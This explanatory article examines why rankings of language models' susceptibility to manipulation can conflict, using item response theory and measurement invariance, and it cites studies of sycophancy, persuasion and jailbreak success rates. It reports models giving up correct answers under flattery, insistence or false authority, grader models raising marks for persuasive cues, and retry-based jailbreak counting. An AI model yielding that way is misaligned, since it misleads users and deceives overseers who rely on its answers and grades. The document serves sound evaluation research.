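# Comparing how easily AI models are manipulated: measurement invariance, item response theory and the limits of leaderboards

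## What it means for one model to be less manipulable than another

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user flatters them, keeps insisting, or claims expertise that nobody can check. Researchers measure this weakness by giving several models the same test cases and counting how often each one gives in. They often publish the counts as a ranking, and readers take a higher rank to mean that a model is harder to manipulate. That is sometimes correct, but a small invented example shows how it can be wrong.

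Suppose model A gives in to 10% of flattery attempts and 40% of false-authority attempts, in which the user pretends to be an expert, while model B gives in to 20% of each. An evaluator whose test is 80% flattery and 20% false authority gets 16% for A (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40) and 20% for B, and reports that A is harder to manipulate. Another evaluator uses 20% flattery and 80% false authority, gets 34% for A and 20% for B, and reports the opposite. A ranks as harder to manipulate when flattery makes up more than two thirds of the attempts, and B does when it makes up less, but nothing about the models determines which mix an evaluator should use.

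Real models show the same pattern. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight models with their reasoning modes switched off, then pushed each model for three turns toward a chosen answer. Some of the questions have no known answer, such as the exact number of stars in a particular galaxy. On those, Qwen3.5-397B never adopted the pushed figure, while Gemini-3-Flash adopted it in 35.6% of conversations. On contested political questions the two swapped places: Qwen endorsed the pushed stance in 21.4% of conversations and Gemini in 2.3%. In a test that mixed only these two kinds of question, Qwen would come out ahead whenever the unanswerable ones made up more than about 35% of the total. (The political questions cover just five topics, so the exact crossing point is soft.)

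The two imaginary evaluators failed to agree on what statisticians call an estimand, the exact quantity, defined over a stated population of tasks and attempts, that a score is meant to estimate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who compares two models' scores is comparing two estimands. They point out that no one would call a drug superior because its two-year survival rate was higher than the standard treatment's three-year rate.

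### Which changes of answer count

Susceptibility to manipulation is how far a model's answers or actions move under influence that gives it no good reason to change them. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a good reason. If a model revises a diagnosis after the user supplies a new lab result, that is warranted updating, but if it does so when the user has expressed only displeasure, that is unwarranted yielding.

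To distinguish unsupported yielding from rational updating, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, rather than by whether the new answer is right. Credible evidence can point to a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. In practice, evaluators still rely on answer keys. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, count unsupported yielding only on questions the model first got right, where the user then names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?". They count rational updating only on questions the model first got wrong, after it receives a reference note containing real evidence.

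A test that measures how often a model yields to pressure, but not how often it updates when it should, can reward the wrong thing. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a source described as trustworthy made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus looks better on the first result alone, but it rarely adopted the suggestion from either source, and its two rates differed by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet. Training can produce the same ambiguity. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure, its unsupported yielding on one fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 points, while its rational updating fell by about 50.

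In some cases the distinction can't be drawn, because a user's opinion is also evidence, though usually weak. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) handles this by asking a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion in the user's own voice. It counts as sycophancy only the extra shift when the opinion is the user's. The method needs no answer key, which is an advantage on moral questions. But it measures something narrower than susceptibility, since a model that shifted just as much for a third party's opinion as for the user's would score zero.

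Legal disputes can also lack an agreed correct answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeals on which the human judges had split and asked models to decide them after reading arguments from stronger and weaker advocates. They write that a good judge must be "persuadable, but not unduly so", and therefore look at how much a model's decision depends on who argued each side.

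### Kinds of test, and the parts of a test case

In a persuasion test, the model answers a question and then reads arguments for a different answer, often over several turns. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) presents arguments for wrong answers when the model starts out right and for right answers when it starts out wrong, to detect both gullibility and stubbornness. Sycophancy tests check whether a model agrees with the user against the evidence. Biased-cue tests put a hint in the question itself, such as a remark that an expert favours option B.

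Two further kinds of test come from security research. Planted-instruction tests are for agents, which are models that read web pages or e-mail and act through software tools. The evaluator puts an instruction the user never gave into that material and records whether the agent carries it out. In jailbreak tests, the evaluator writes requests meant to get a model to do something its developer forbids.

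Even within one of these families, tests with the same label can measure different behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point to two benchmarks meant to measure sycophancy that place Gemini at opposite ends of their rankings. Gemini is at the sycophantic end in SycEval, which counts how often factual rebuttals change a model's answer, and at the other end in ELEPHANT, which looks at whether models validate users and play things down when giving personal advice.

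The smallest unit of any such test is the item, which consists of a task, a manipulation attempt, a task format and a rule for scoring the response. One of Yang and colleagues' items asks at what temperature water boils at standard pressure, and the manipulation attempt is a user who keeps saying 110 °C. The opening turn serves as the neutral condition, which is the same task without the manipulation attempt. It matters because a model that already believed the answer was 110 °C has not yielded to the user, and Yang and colleagues drop such conversations. The task format is how the evaluator delivers the item and collects the answer, here a four-turn chat in free text. Other tests use multiple choice, a single turn, or an agent with tools.

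A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the response counts as manipulated. Yang and colleagues used two models as judges and told them to label each reply's final answer, ignoring apologies and tone. Where the two judges agreed, three human annotators sided with them on 118 of 120 sampled replies.

Security researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of goals or attempts that a judge decides produced the unwanted behaviour. Counting goals can give a very different rate from counting attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success. The rate per attempt is 1%, but if the evaluator makes 392 attempts and counts the goal as reached when any one of them works, the rate is 98%.

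### Four confounds

A confound here is anything other than susceptibility that can raise one model's score above another's. Four confounds recur in the research.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's expressed belief follows the user's. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. When users asked questions in conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7. When users assigned a task that took the doubtful claim for granted, the same three models scored 19, 17 and 18. All 18 models in the study deferred more when given a task, and Claude Fable 5 no longer scored lower than the other two.

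How manipulable a model appears depends on the choice of attempts. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment that applied 12 pressure wordings, by two independent writers, to the same questions. Compared with a standard script, the new wordings lowered the measured rate of collapse by an average of 13.2 percentage points for one small model and 29.0 for another. These estimates are rough because only 23 to 37 questions per model passed the entry check, but a gap of about that size between models is enough to reorder a ranking. Yang and colleagues found a smaller difference between types of wording, with adoption in 15.0% of conversations for plain repetition and about 13% for fallacious or emotional wording. However, they varied only an opening sentence and kept the push itself word for word the same. Even so, adoption ranged from 9.1% to 17.4% across the individual openings.

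Which of two models appears more manipulable can depend on the scoring rule, even when both rules are defensible. On Yang and colleagues' hardest logic puzzles, GPT-5.6-Luna endorsed the answer it was pushed towards in 12.5% of conversations and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 13.3%, if only the last reply counts. If an endorsement at any point after the pushing starts counts, Qwen's rate stays at 13.3% but Luna's rises to 59.8%, because Luna often conceded and then withdrew the concession. Judges can also make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, which shifts the scores even when the models behave the same way.

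Models differ in what they know before anyone pushes them. On those same puzzles, models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% about puzzles they could not, so a better puzzle-solver will tend to look more resistant. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how settled models' answers were by asking each question up to 100 times without pressure. Llama 3.3 70B later switched on 7.0% of the economics questions it had always answered the same way and on 77.2% of the others. But uncertainty does not explain all the differences between models. Olmo 3.1 32B's answers were among the least settled of the seven models, yet it switched least often on three of the four question sets.

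### Latent traits, the logistic curve and logits

Calling one model "less manipulable" than another assumes that each model has some stable degree of resistance and that the test measures it. Psychologists call an unobserved property inferred from a pattern of responses a latent trait. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue that evaluators should study AI systems this way, by varying conditions systematically and inferring dispositions from the results, because a single accuracy score cannot distinguish a model that revises its answers in response to evidence from one that defers to authority.

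Item response theory (IRT), a family of models that psychologists developed for exams, turns the idea into arithmetic. Its two-parameter logistic curve gives the chance that a respondent passes an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here passing means resisting the manipulation attempt, and θ (theta) is the model's resistance. The item's difficulty, b, is the level of resistance at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing changes around that level. For a model with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0 and a = 1.5, the exponent is −1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, P is 1/1.22, or 82%. If b were 2 instead, the same model would pass 18% of the time.

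The quantity a(θ − b) is a logit, or log-odds. The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P).

| Probability | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2.9 | −2.2 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Logits stretch the ends of the probability scale. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.2 logits, while going from 95% to 99%, a smaller change in percentage points, is a step of about 1.65. Botas and colleagues compute their score in logits because even a small change in probability takes a lot of evidence near certainty.

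Logits also show the problem of unequal starting points. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) describes a model as starting with some margin in favour of the truth. A manipulation attempt pushes the model toward a false answer, and its answer flips only if the push exceeds the margin. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that model C starts 3 logits in favour of the truth and a false expert pushes it by 2. It ends at 1 and keeps its answer. Model D starts at 1, the same expert pushes it by 1.5, and it ends at −0.5 and flips. Counting flips makes D the more manipulable model, although C moved further.

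As long as a is positive, the curve also implies that a higher θ raises the chance of passing every item, so a model that is ahead on one item must be ahead on all of them. No pair of θ values can therefore reproduce the results of the invented models A and B, or those of Qwen and Gemini on stars and politics. Either resistance to flattery and resistance to false authority are separate traits, or the items work differently for different models at the same level of the trait, which would violate what psychometricians call measurement invariance. De Marez and colleagues found some evidence of common structure when they compared 13 manipulation types across 56 models. The order of effectiveness within a typical model closely matched the overall order (a median rank correlation of 0.93). But even if false experts work better than hesitant users on every model, the ranking of the models can still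 change from one type of attempt to the next.

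## Theory: when scores from different models can be compared

A test is measurement invariant across groups if respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of every possible score, whichever group they come from. The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, a presidential address to the Psychometric Society that credits the idea to Mellenbergh. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to language models and write it like this:

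F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the trait, g is the group, F is the distribution of scores, and the vertical bar means "given". Once an evaluator knows how resistant a model is to manipulation, learning which company built it should not help predict its score. If it does, the score reflects something about that company's models besides resistance.

Invariance always refers to particular groups. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but lose that invariance when a researcher also divides each sex by age. Similarly, a test might be invariant between two developers' models until a researcher also separates the small models from the large ones.

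### Loadings, intercepts and the levels of invariance

To check the condition, researchers usually assume a straight-line relation between the trait and the score on an item:

X = α + λξ + ε

The loading, λ, is how many points the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept, α, is the expected score when the trait is at zero. The residual, ε, is everything else, including chance and anything specific to that item. Item response theory has equivalent parameters on the logit scale. Since a(θ − b) equals aθ − ab, the discrimination a acts as the loading and −ab as the intercept.

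Researchers then ask how many of these quantities match across groups, adding one requirement at a time.

| Level | What must match across groups | What an evaluator may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which traits | No scores yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships and spreads, such as how steeply resistance rises with model size |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Group averages |
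| Strict | Also the variance of the residuals | Individuals from different groups, in Meredith's view |

If even the configural level fails, the groups' scale scores can't be compared at all, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a cross-country study of job strain, gives the usual reading of the next two levels, which is that loadings must be equal to compare relationships and variances across groups, and intercepts must be equal to compare averages.

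Unequal intercepts can give equally resistant models different scores. Suppose two families of models, P and Q, have the same average resistance, ξ = 5. They take a test of four items, each scored for how firmly a reply keeps to the correct answer. On three items, α = 1 and λ = 1 for both families, so both average 6. The fourth is a multiple-choice item that lists the user's wrong answer first, and Q's models tend to choose the first option. This lowers Q's α to −1 on that item, so Q averages 4 there while P averages 6. Over the whole test, P averages 6 and Q averages 5.5. Q would still trail if its true resistance were slightly higher than P's, since at ξ = 5.3 it would average only 5.8. Testing more models from each family would make the estimate of this false gap more precise but would not shrink the gap.

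If loadings are equal, score differences within one family can still be compared with those within another. If the large models in each family are 2 units more resistant than the small ones, their test average is 2 points higher in both families, because the intercepts cancel out.

A shift in one item out of four is fairly easy to find, because the other three don't show it. But if Q's intercept were 2 points lower on every item, the scores would be exactly the same as if Q's resistance were 2 units lower, and no one could distinguish the two cases by comparing the items with one another.

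Something similar happens when researchers give language models personality questionnaires. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) represents response bias as an offset that each respondent adds to every answer, on top of the trait. Reverse-worded items expose it, because someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) quotes figures by Meyer and colleagues for 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Correlations between scores on normally worded and reverse-worded items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in models, compared with 9–16% in people. The questionnaires didn't put the models under pressure, so the figures don't carry over directly to sycophancy tests, but the design problem does. If agreeing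 with the user counts as yielding on every item, the score alone can't separate a habit of saying yes from a response to pressure.

Most manipulation tests record only whether the model gave in. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that with such pass/fail items, equal loadings and intercepts are not enough to compare groups' average trait levels, because differences in residual variance also affect pass rates. Suppose a model passes whenever its firmness on a reply exceeds a threshold, and two model families both average one unit above it. If firmness is normally distributed across replies, a family with a standard deviation of 1 passes 84% of the time, and a family with a standard deviation of 2 passes 69% of the time. The second family looks easier to manipulate, although its average firmness is the same.

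Leaderboards compare single models rather than family averages, which requires even stricter conditions. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) examines when two people from different groups who have the same total score also have the same expected trait level. Equal loadings and intercepts aren't enough, because a score is partly noise and the best estimate for each person lies between their score and their own group's average. The group averages must also match, and so must omega, the share of the variance in total scores that the trait accounts for. When omega is the same in both groups but the averages differ, two people with the same score differ in expected trait level by the difference between the group averages multiplied by (1 − omega). If two family averages are one standard deviation apart, two models with identical scores, one from each family, differ in expected resistance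 by 0.2 standard deviations at an omega of 0.8 and by 0.05 at an omega of 0.95.

AI evaluators have an advantage over psychologists here. As Sühr and colleagues note, a model can start every test afresh, and the test can be far longer than any person would sit through. A longer test with varied items raises omega. Rerunning the same few items averages out the randomness in individual replies, but not the effects peculiar to those items.

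### Who is the respondent?

All of this assumes many respondents in each group, but a comparison of two models has only one in each. The loading is the covariance of score and trait across respondents, divided by the variance of the trait. With a single respondent that variance is zero, so the loading is undefined. Researchers have treated a model as an individual, as a whole population and as a collection of personas. Sühr and colleagues list this choice of unit among the field's open problems and want researchers to justify it instead of making it case by case.

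Treating each model as a respondent and each developer's family as a group is the closest match to ordinary testing. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, arrange results in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each question, as an examiner would for pupils. One of their datasets, from a public leaderboard of open models, covers 4,416 models and 21,176 questions. Sühr and colleagues point out that many models on that leaderboard derive from a few pre-trained ones, so the rows are far from independent. Manipulation studies cover far fewer models, often between seven and twenty, and a family may contribute two or three, which is too few to estimate a loading for each family with any confidence.

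There is some evidence that models differ in the stable way this approach requires. *Machine individuality* (2026) analysed 74.9 million ratings that ten open-weight models gave to more than 100,000 words, and found differences that neither response bias nor random noise could explain. It is harder to identify what such differences represent. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found one dominant dimension of variation. Human ratings of the items linked it to talk of an inner life, but also, substantially, to how socially desirable the answers were. A strong common factor in a set of manipulation tests could likewise reflect general politeness or knowledge of the subject matter, rather than how easily the models are manipulated.

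A researcher can also run one model many times and treat the runs as respondents. Sühr and colleagues did this with GPT-4, which answered a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. They had to drop 18 items because the answer never varied. For the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", the loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 across the runs of GPT-4, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers and 6% in the model's. They call the idea of a model as a population disputable, and it looks even weaker for resistance to manipulation, because every run comes from the same model with the same resistance. The variation between runs is mostly chance, so a factor fitted to it does not describe how models differ. Repeated runs are useful for estimating how often one model gives in on one item.

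Some researchers create the missing variation by giving one model the details of many different people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared the models' answers with those of humans. When the prompts contained only demographic details, the answers from Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b had the same structure as the human ones, but the procedure had to remove one item for DeepSeek V4-Flash and several for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Even a good match may be due to chance. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), the similarity between models' and people's answers to one questionnaire was within the range expected by chance for 10 of 37 models, including some that passed the conventional threshold for an "identical structure". The variation also comes from personas that the researcher wrote, so it shows how well a model plays different people, while an evaluator of manipulation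 wants to know about the model itself.

A questionnaire's items can be consistent with each other even when its assumed factor structure doesn't fit the answers, so the structure has to be checked separately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three language models answered a personality questionnaire. The standard index of internal consistency was acceptable in some cases where the human factor structure fitted the models' answers very badly. The models also tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale.

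A third design treats task formats as the groups and has the same models answer in each format. Psychometricians already allow this. Wu, Li and Zumbo count the same respondents on different occasions as separate groups, and *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* tested whether a tobacco-dependence questionnaire was invariant between its web and paper versions. Because the respondents are the same in every group, a difference between Claude's scores in chat and in multiple choice can't be due to a difference between Claude and some other model.

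Even a handful of models can then show that a change of format affects models differently. In Botas and colleagues' study of deference, scores rose when users assigned tasks instead of asking questions. If the change of format had only moved the intercept, every model's score would have risen by the same amount, but Claude Fable 5's rose by 18 points, Muse Spark 1.1's by 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 11. This design is the most useful of the three for comparing two named models. However, it tests only whether formats are interchangeable, and two models could still respond differently to particular items within every format.

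### Invariance between language models

Sühr and colleagues mainly object to giving language models tests designed for people, but they extend the argument to comparisons between models. Their example is MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. By their count, it has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer can therefore raise a model's average score a good deal by training it further on legal texts, and they write that it would be absurd to say the model's general intelligence had risen. Because developers train their models on different data and to different degrees, the same total score can reflect different things in different models, so evaluators can't assume invariance.

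The argument applies at least as well to manipulation. If a developer has trained a model on thousands of examples of flattery, test items that use flattery may be easier for it than its general resistance to manipulation would predict. A test made up mostly of such items would then overstate the model's general resistance.

Sühr and colleagues concede that none of this stops a benchmark from ranking models, and they regard rankings as useful for driving research. Image recognition provides good evidence that rankings can hold up. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous benchmarks, accuracy changed but the order of the models stayed nearly the same. However, Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only when the models have learned from the same data, which commercial chatbots haven't. A benchmark can therefore show that one chatbot did better on a given dataset, but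 it gives limited reason to expect the same order on another.

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) attribute part of the problem to how evaluators treat error. An average score makes sense if errors are random and cancel out, but language models' responses also shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. They therefore add a term for each of these to the usual equation, in which an observed score is the true score plus noise. Benchmarks tend to use one phrasing per question, so the effect of phrasing has little chance to cancel out.

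Researchers who switch to item response theory still have to decide what a score means. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Under the two-parameter curve, with the item properties known, a pass on an item with a discrimination of 2 counts four times as much as a pass on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. Two models that each resist half the attempts can therefore receive different estimates, depending on which attempts they resist.

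### Comparing rates without assuming a trait

Chouldechova and colleagues offer another account of comparability, which doesn't require models to share a latent trait. Suppose 40% of attempts succeed against model A and 65% against model B. These figures are beyond dispute as a description of that test. The claim that new attempts of the same kind would also succeed less often against A is inferential, and it needs a large enough sample drawn in the right way. A significance test helps with this claim but not with the claim that A is safer, which is evaluative because it assumes that the estimated success rate is a good indicator of safety.

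In their framework, the evaluator defines the estimand by writing a threat model that specifies the criteria for success, the distribution of goals that the tested goals represent, and conditions such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. A threat model for a medical chatbot might count an attempt as successful if the final reply endorses a false claim, draw the claims from ones patients actually bring up, and allow three conversational turns. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into one result.

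Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their estimands (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a sound estimate of its estimand (measurement validity).

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B, which reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the 0.89, the model gave 392 responses to each request, a program picked the most promising one, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted it. The 0.31 came from a single response per request. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the two figures would differ widely even if the methods were equally good.

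Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the way attempts are counted affects success rates. They sent Llama 2 7B unmodified requests 50 times each, counted a request as successful if any response was, and got a success rate of 83%. A large earlier study, which also took the best of about 50 tries, had reported 88% on the same model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point difference is only rough, but most of the best method's apparent power could have come from retrying.

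The way of counting can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose each attempt to manipulate model E has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal, while attempts on model F succeed 40% of the time for one goal in twenty and never for the rest. The average success rate per attempt is 1% for E and 2% for F, so E looks safer. But if the attacker gets 392 attempts per goal, the share of goals with at least one success (the best-of-many rate) is about 98% for E and 5% for F. Both counts are correct, but the rate per attempt matters to someone worried about a single misleading message, and the best-of-many rate to someone whose opponent can keep trying. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this mechanism in Llama 2, where changing the sampling settings barely moved the average chance of success but spread small chances over more requests, which raised the best-of-many rate.

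An estimand can be coherent and still be a poor choice. An evaluator could define undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", they write, and the definition would be precise. Validity can also fail if requests labelled harmful are harmless or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies. Using the same test and judge for every model does not prevent either problem.

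### Is invariance necessary?

Some psychometricians deny that comparisons between groups need full invariance. They point out that medical researchers report the average effect of a drug even when it helps some patients more than others, and that an average over items is just as well defined when some items work differently in different groups. They add that a fixed set of items determines what a test measures, so the comparison can stand even if half of the items would give a different result. Removing the items that behave differently can make the comparison worse, because those items may belong to the concept being measured.

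They also doubt that statistics can repair a failure of invariance. Some methods assume that a few items are badly off and discount them, while others assume that all items are slightly off and keep them all. A short test rarely contains enough information to show which assumption is right, so the analyst's choice of method can determine the result. With three or more groups, discounting items can also mean that groups A and B are compared on one set of items, and A and C on another.

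The dispute has been sharpest over international surveys of values. *Non-invariance an overstated problem with misconceived causes* (2023) found that non-invariance did not affect how well such measures related to other variables across cultures. A reply in the same journal, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023), objected that those relationships count as evidence only if the measures are already comparable, and gave two examples in which violations substantially distorted the conclusions. *Against the mainstream* (2023) restated the first paper's case. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a causal question, which seems more productive. If people with the same trait level score differently depending on their group, something other than the trait is affecting their answers, and a researcher can try to find out what it is.

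For language models, the critics are right about averages over a stated population of attempts. The order of the invented models A and B depends on the mix of flattery and false authority. An evaluator with good reason to expect four flatterers for every false expert can report that A gives in less often than B, even if invariance does not hold. Deleting the false-authority items because they work differently for A would hide A's weakness to false experts, which might be what a buyer most wants to know about.

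An evaluator needs measurement invariance to attribute the gap between models A and B to a difference in one underlying resistance to manipulation, or to predict from a resistance score how the models will respond to kinds of manipulation that the test left out. The evaluator also needs it to put scores from different sets of items on one scale, because the shared items can link the sets only if they work the same way for every model.

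An evaluator can rank two models without invariance or an agreed mix of attempts if one gives in less often than the other to every type of attempt in the test. That model's average is lower however the evaluator weights the types. When each model gives in less often to some types, as with A and B, the evaluator can report the full range of differences between their averages. A's rate is 10 points below B's if all the attempts are flattery and 20 points above it if they all invoke false authority.

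## Persuasion experiments and the problem of unequal starting points

Experiments that compare how easily models are persuaded often produce conflicting rankings, partly because the models differ in accuracy and certainty before anyone argues with them.

### Do larger models resist better?

Tan and colleagues tested nine models on 650 exam questions and 472 questions about safety, all multiple choice, and argued against both right and wrong first answers. In each conversation, the model read three messages that all used the same technique, one of seven, the simplest of which was repeating the claim. GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its right answers on the exam questions and 12% on the safety questions. The figures were 71% and 24% for GPT-4o mini, and 97% and 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. The other six models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma 2 series and had 7 to 9 billion parameters,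 the adjustable numbers inside a model whose count is the usual measure of its size.

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a text was hateful. After four rounds of persuasion, average robustness across the three domains was 71.7% for GPT-4o mini, 49.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, 32.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, 21.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, 19.7% for Mistral 7B and 3.5% for Llama 3.2 3B.

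Models used as graders can also be targets of persuasion. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models mark maths solutions out of 5. The solutions came from six benchmarks and contained deliberate mistakes, and the researchers added one of seven persuasive cues, such as flattery or a claim of expert approval. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and ten open-weight models from the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series. In the four models with detailed results, the most effective cue raised the average mark in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 3.55% across those 22.

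In their experiment on legal appeals, Suttle and Lillis tested 20 set-ups of somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3. They measured how far advocates' win rates were from 50%. A judge scores 0 if it sides equally often with every advocate, and 0.5 if it always sides with the same advocate in each pairing. The scores ranged from 0.08 to about 0.20.

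Newer models have replaced most of these, so the individual scores matter less than whether the experiments agree. The experiments disagree about size.

| Test and measure | Larger model | Smaller model | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions: right answers abandoned | GPT-4o, 51% | GPT-4o mini, 71% | Larger |
| Yes/no questions: robustness | Qwen2.5-72B, 32.5% | Qwen2.5-7B, 49.3% | Smaller |
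| Appeals, two advocates: persuadability score | Qwen3-32B, 0.20 | Qwen3-8B, 0.12 | Smaller |
| Appeals, one opposing argument after the model's own decision: decisions reversed | Qwen3-32B, 69% | Qwen3-8B, 78% | Larger |

Hwang and colleagues also found GPT-4o more susceptible than GPT-4o mini, the reverse of the order on the exam questions. (Elsewhere in the paper they call GPT-4o the most robust model they tested, which is hard to square with that.)

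Huang and colleagues argue that comparing two Qwen2.5 models isolates the effect of size. But they suggest that the larger model may also have had more of the training that makes models agreeable, so size may not be the only difference. Most of the gap between the models comes from the hate-speech questions, where the small model scored 61.1% and the large one 19.6%. On general knowledge, the large model was slightly ahead, at 60.7% against 57.9%.

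The legal experiment shows how a weak model can appear resistant to persuasion. GPT-5 nano, set to minimal reasoning, had the lowest persuadability score of any model when two advocates argued against each other. But when it read only an argument against its earlier decision, it reversed that decision in 82% of trials. Swapping the order of the two advocates changed its verdict 58% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge that decides at random would score zero for persuadability, because every advocate would win half the time.

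Two strong models also switched rank in the one-argument trials. With both on their higher reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 11% of its decisions and GPT-5.1 reversed 17% when given only the opposing argument. When the conversation also contained the model's own earlier decision, Claude reversed 55% and GPT-5.1 reversed 11%.

### Rankings of recent models

The conflicts persist in newer models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 short moral stories and a set of arithmetic problems. Each trial replays a question and the model's own answer, adds one line from the user and asks for the answer again. The neutral condition omits only the user's line. The effect of the line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it, which excludes changed answers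 that would have occurred anyway.

On the moral stories, some lines presented the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, and others challenged the model's answer without proposing another. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.1. A mild challenge moved GPT-5 mini by 4.7 points and Haiku by 21.7. Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of pressure was −0.01, so how easily a model yielded to opinions did not predict how easily it yielded to challenges.

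Conversation length can also change how models rank. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle both images and text. In single-turn trials, Grok-4.2-Reasoning sided with the user in its reasoning 37.1% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the best model. In multi-turn trials, its rate was 10.9%, the lowest of the five.

### Each model gets its own test

A model can only abandon a right answer if it gave one first, so researchers often compute flip rates only on the questions each model initially got right. As a result, each model is scored on a different set of questions. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's flip rate on exam questions is based on the 363 it first answered correctly, and Mistral-7B-v0.2's is based on 157. GPT-4o's set probably includes harder questions and Mistral's a larger share of lucky guesses, either of which could inflate that model's flip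 rate.

The denominators also cause misreadings. GPT-4o first answered 55.85% of the exam questions correctly and kept 48.92% of those correct answers, which is 27.32% of all the questions. Tan and colleagues write that it kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases, but that figure is a share of all the questions, including those it got wrong at the start.

Huang and colleagues' published formula for robustness subtracts from 100% the share of all questions on which a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Taken literally, this favors models that start with fewer right answers, since a model that starts with 40% right can't score below 60%. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.5% on the medical questions, which under this formula would require it to have started with at least 98.5% right. The researchers therefore probably calculated the share only among questions the model first answered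 correctly, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

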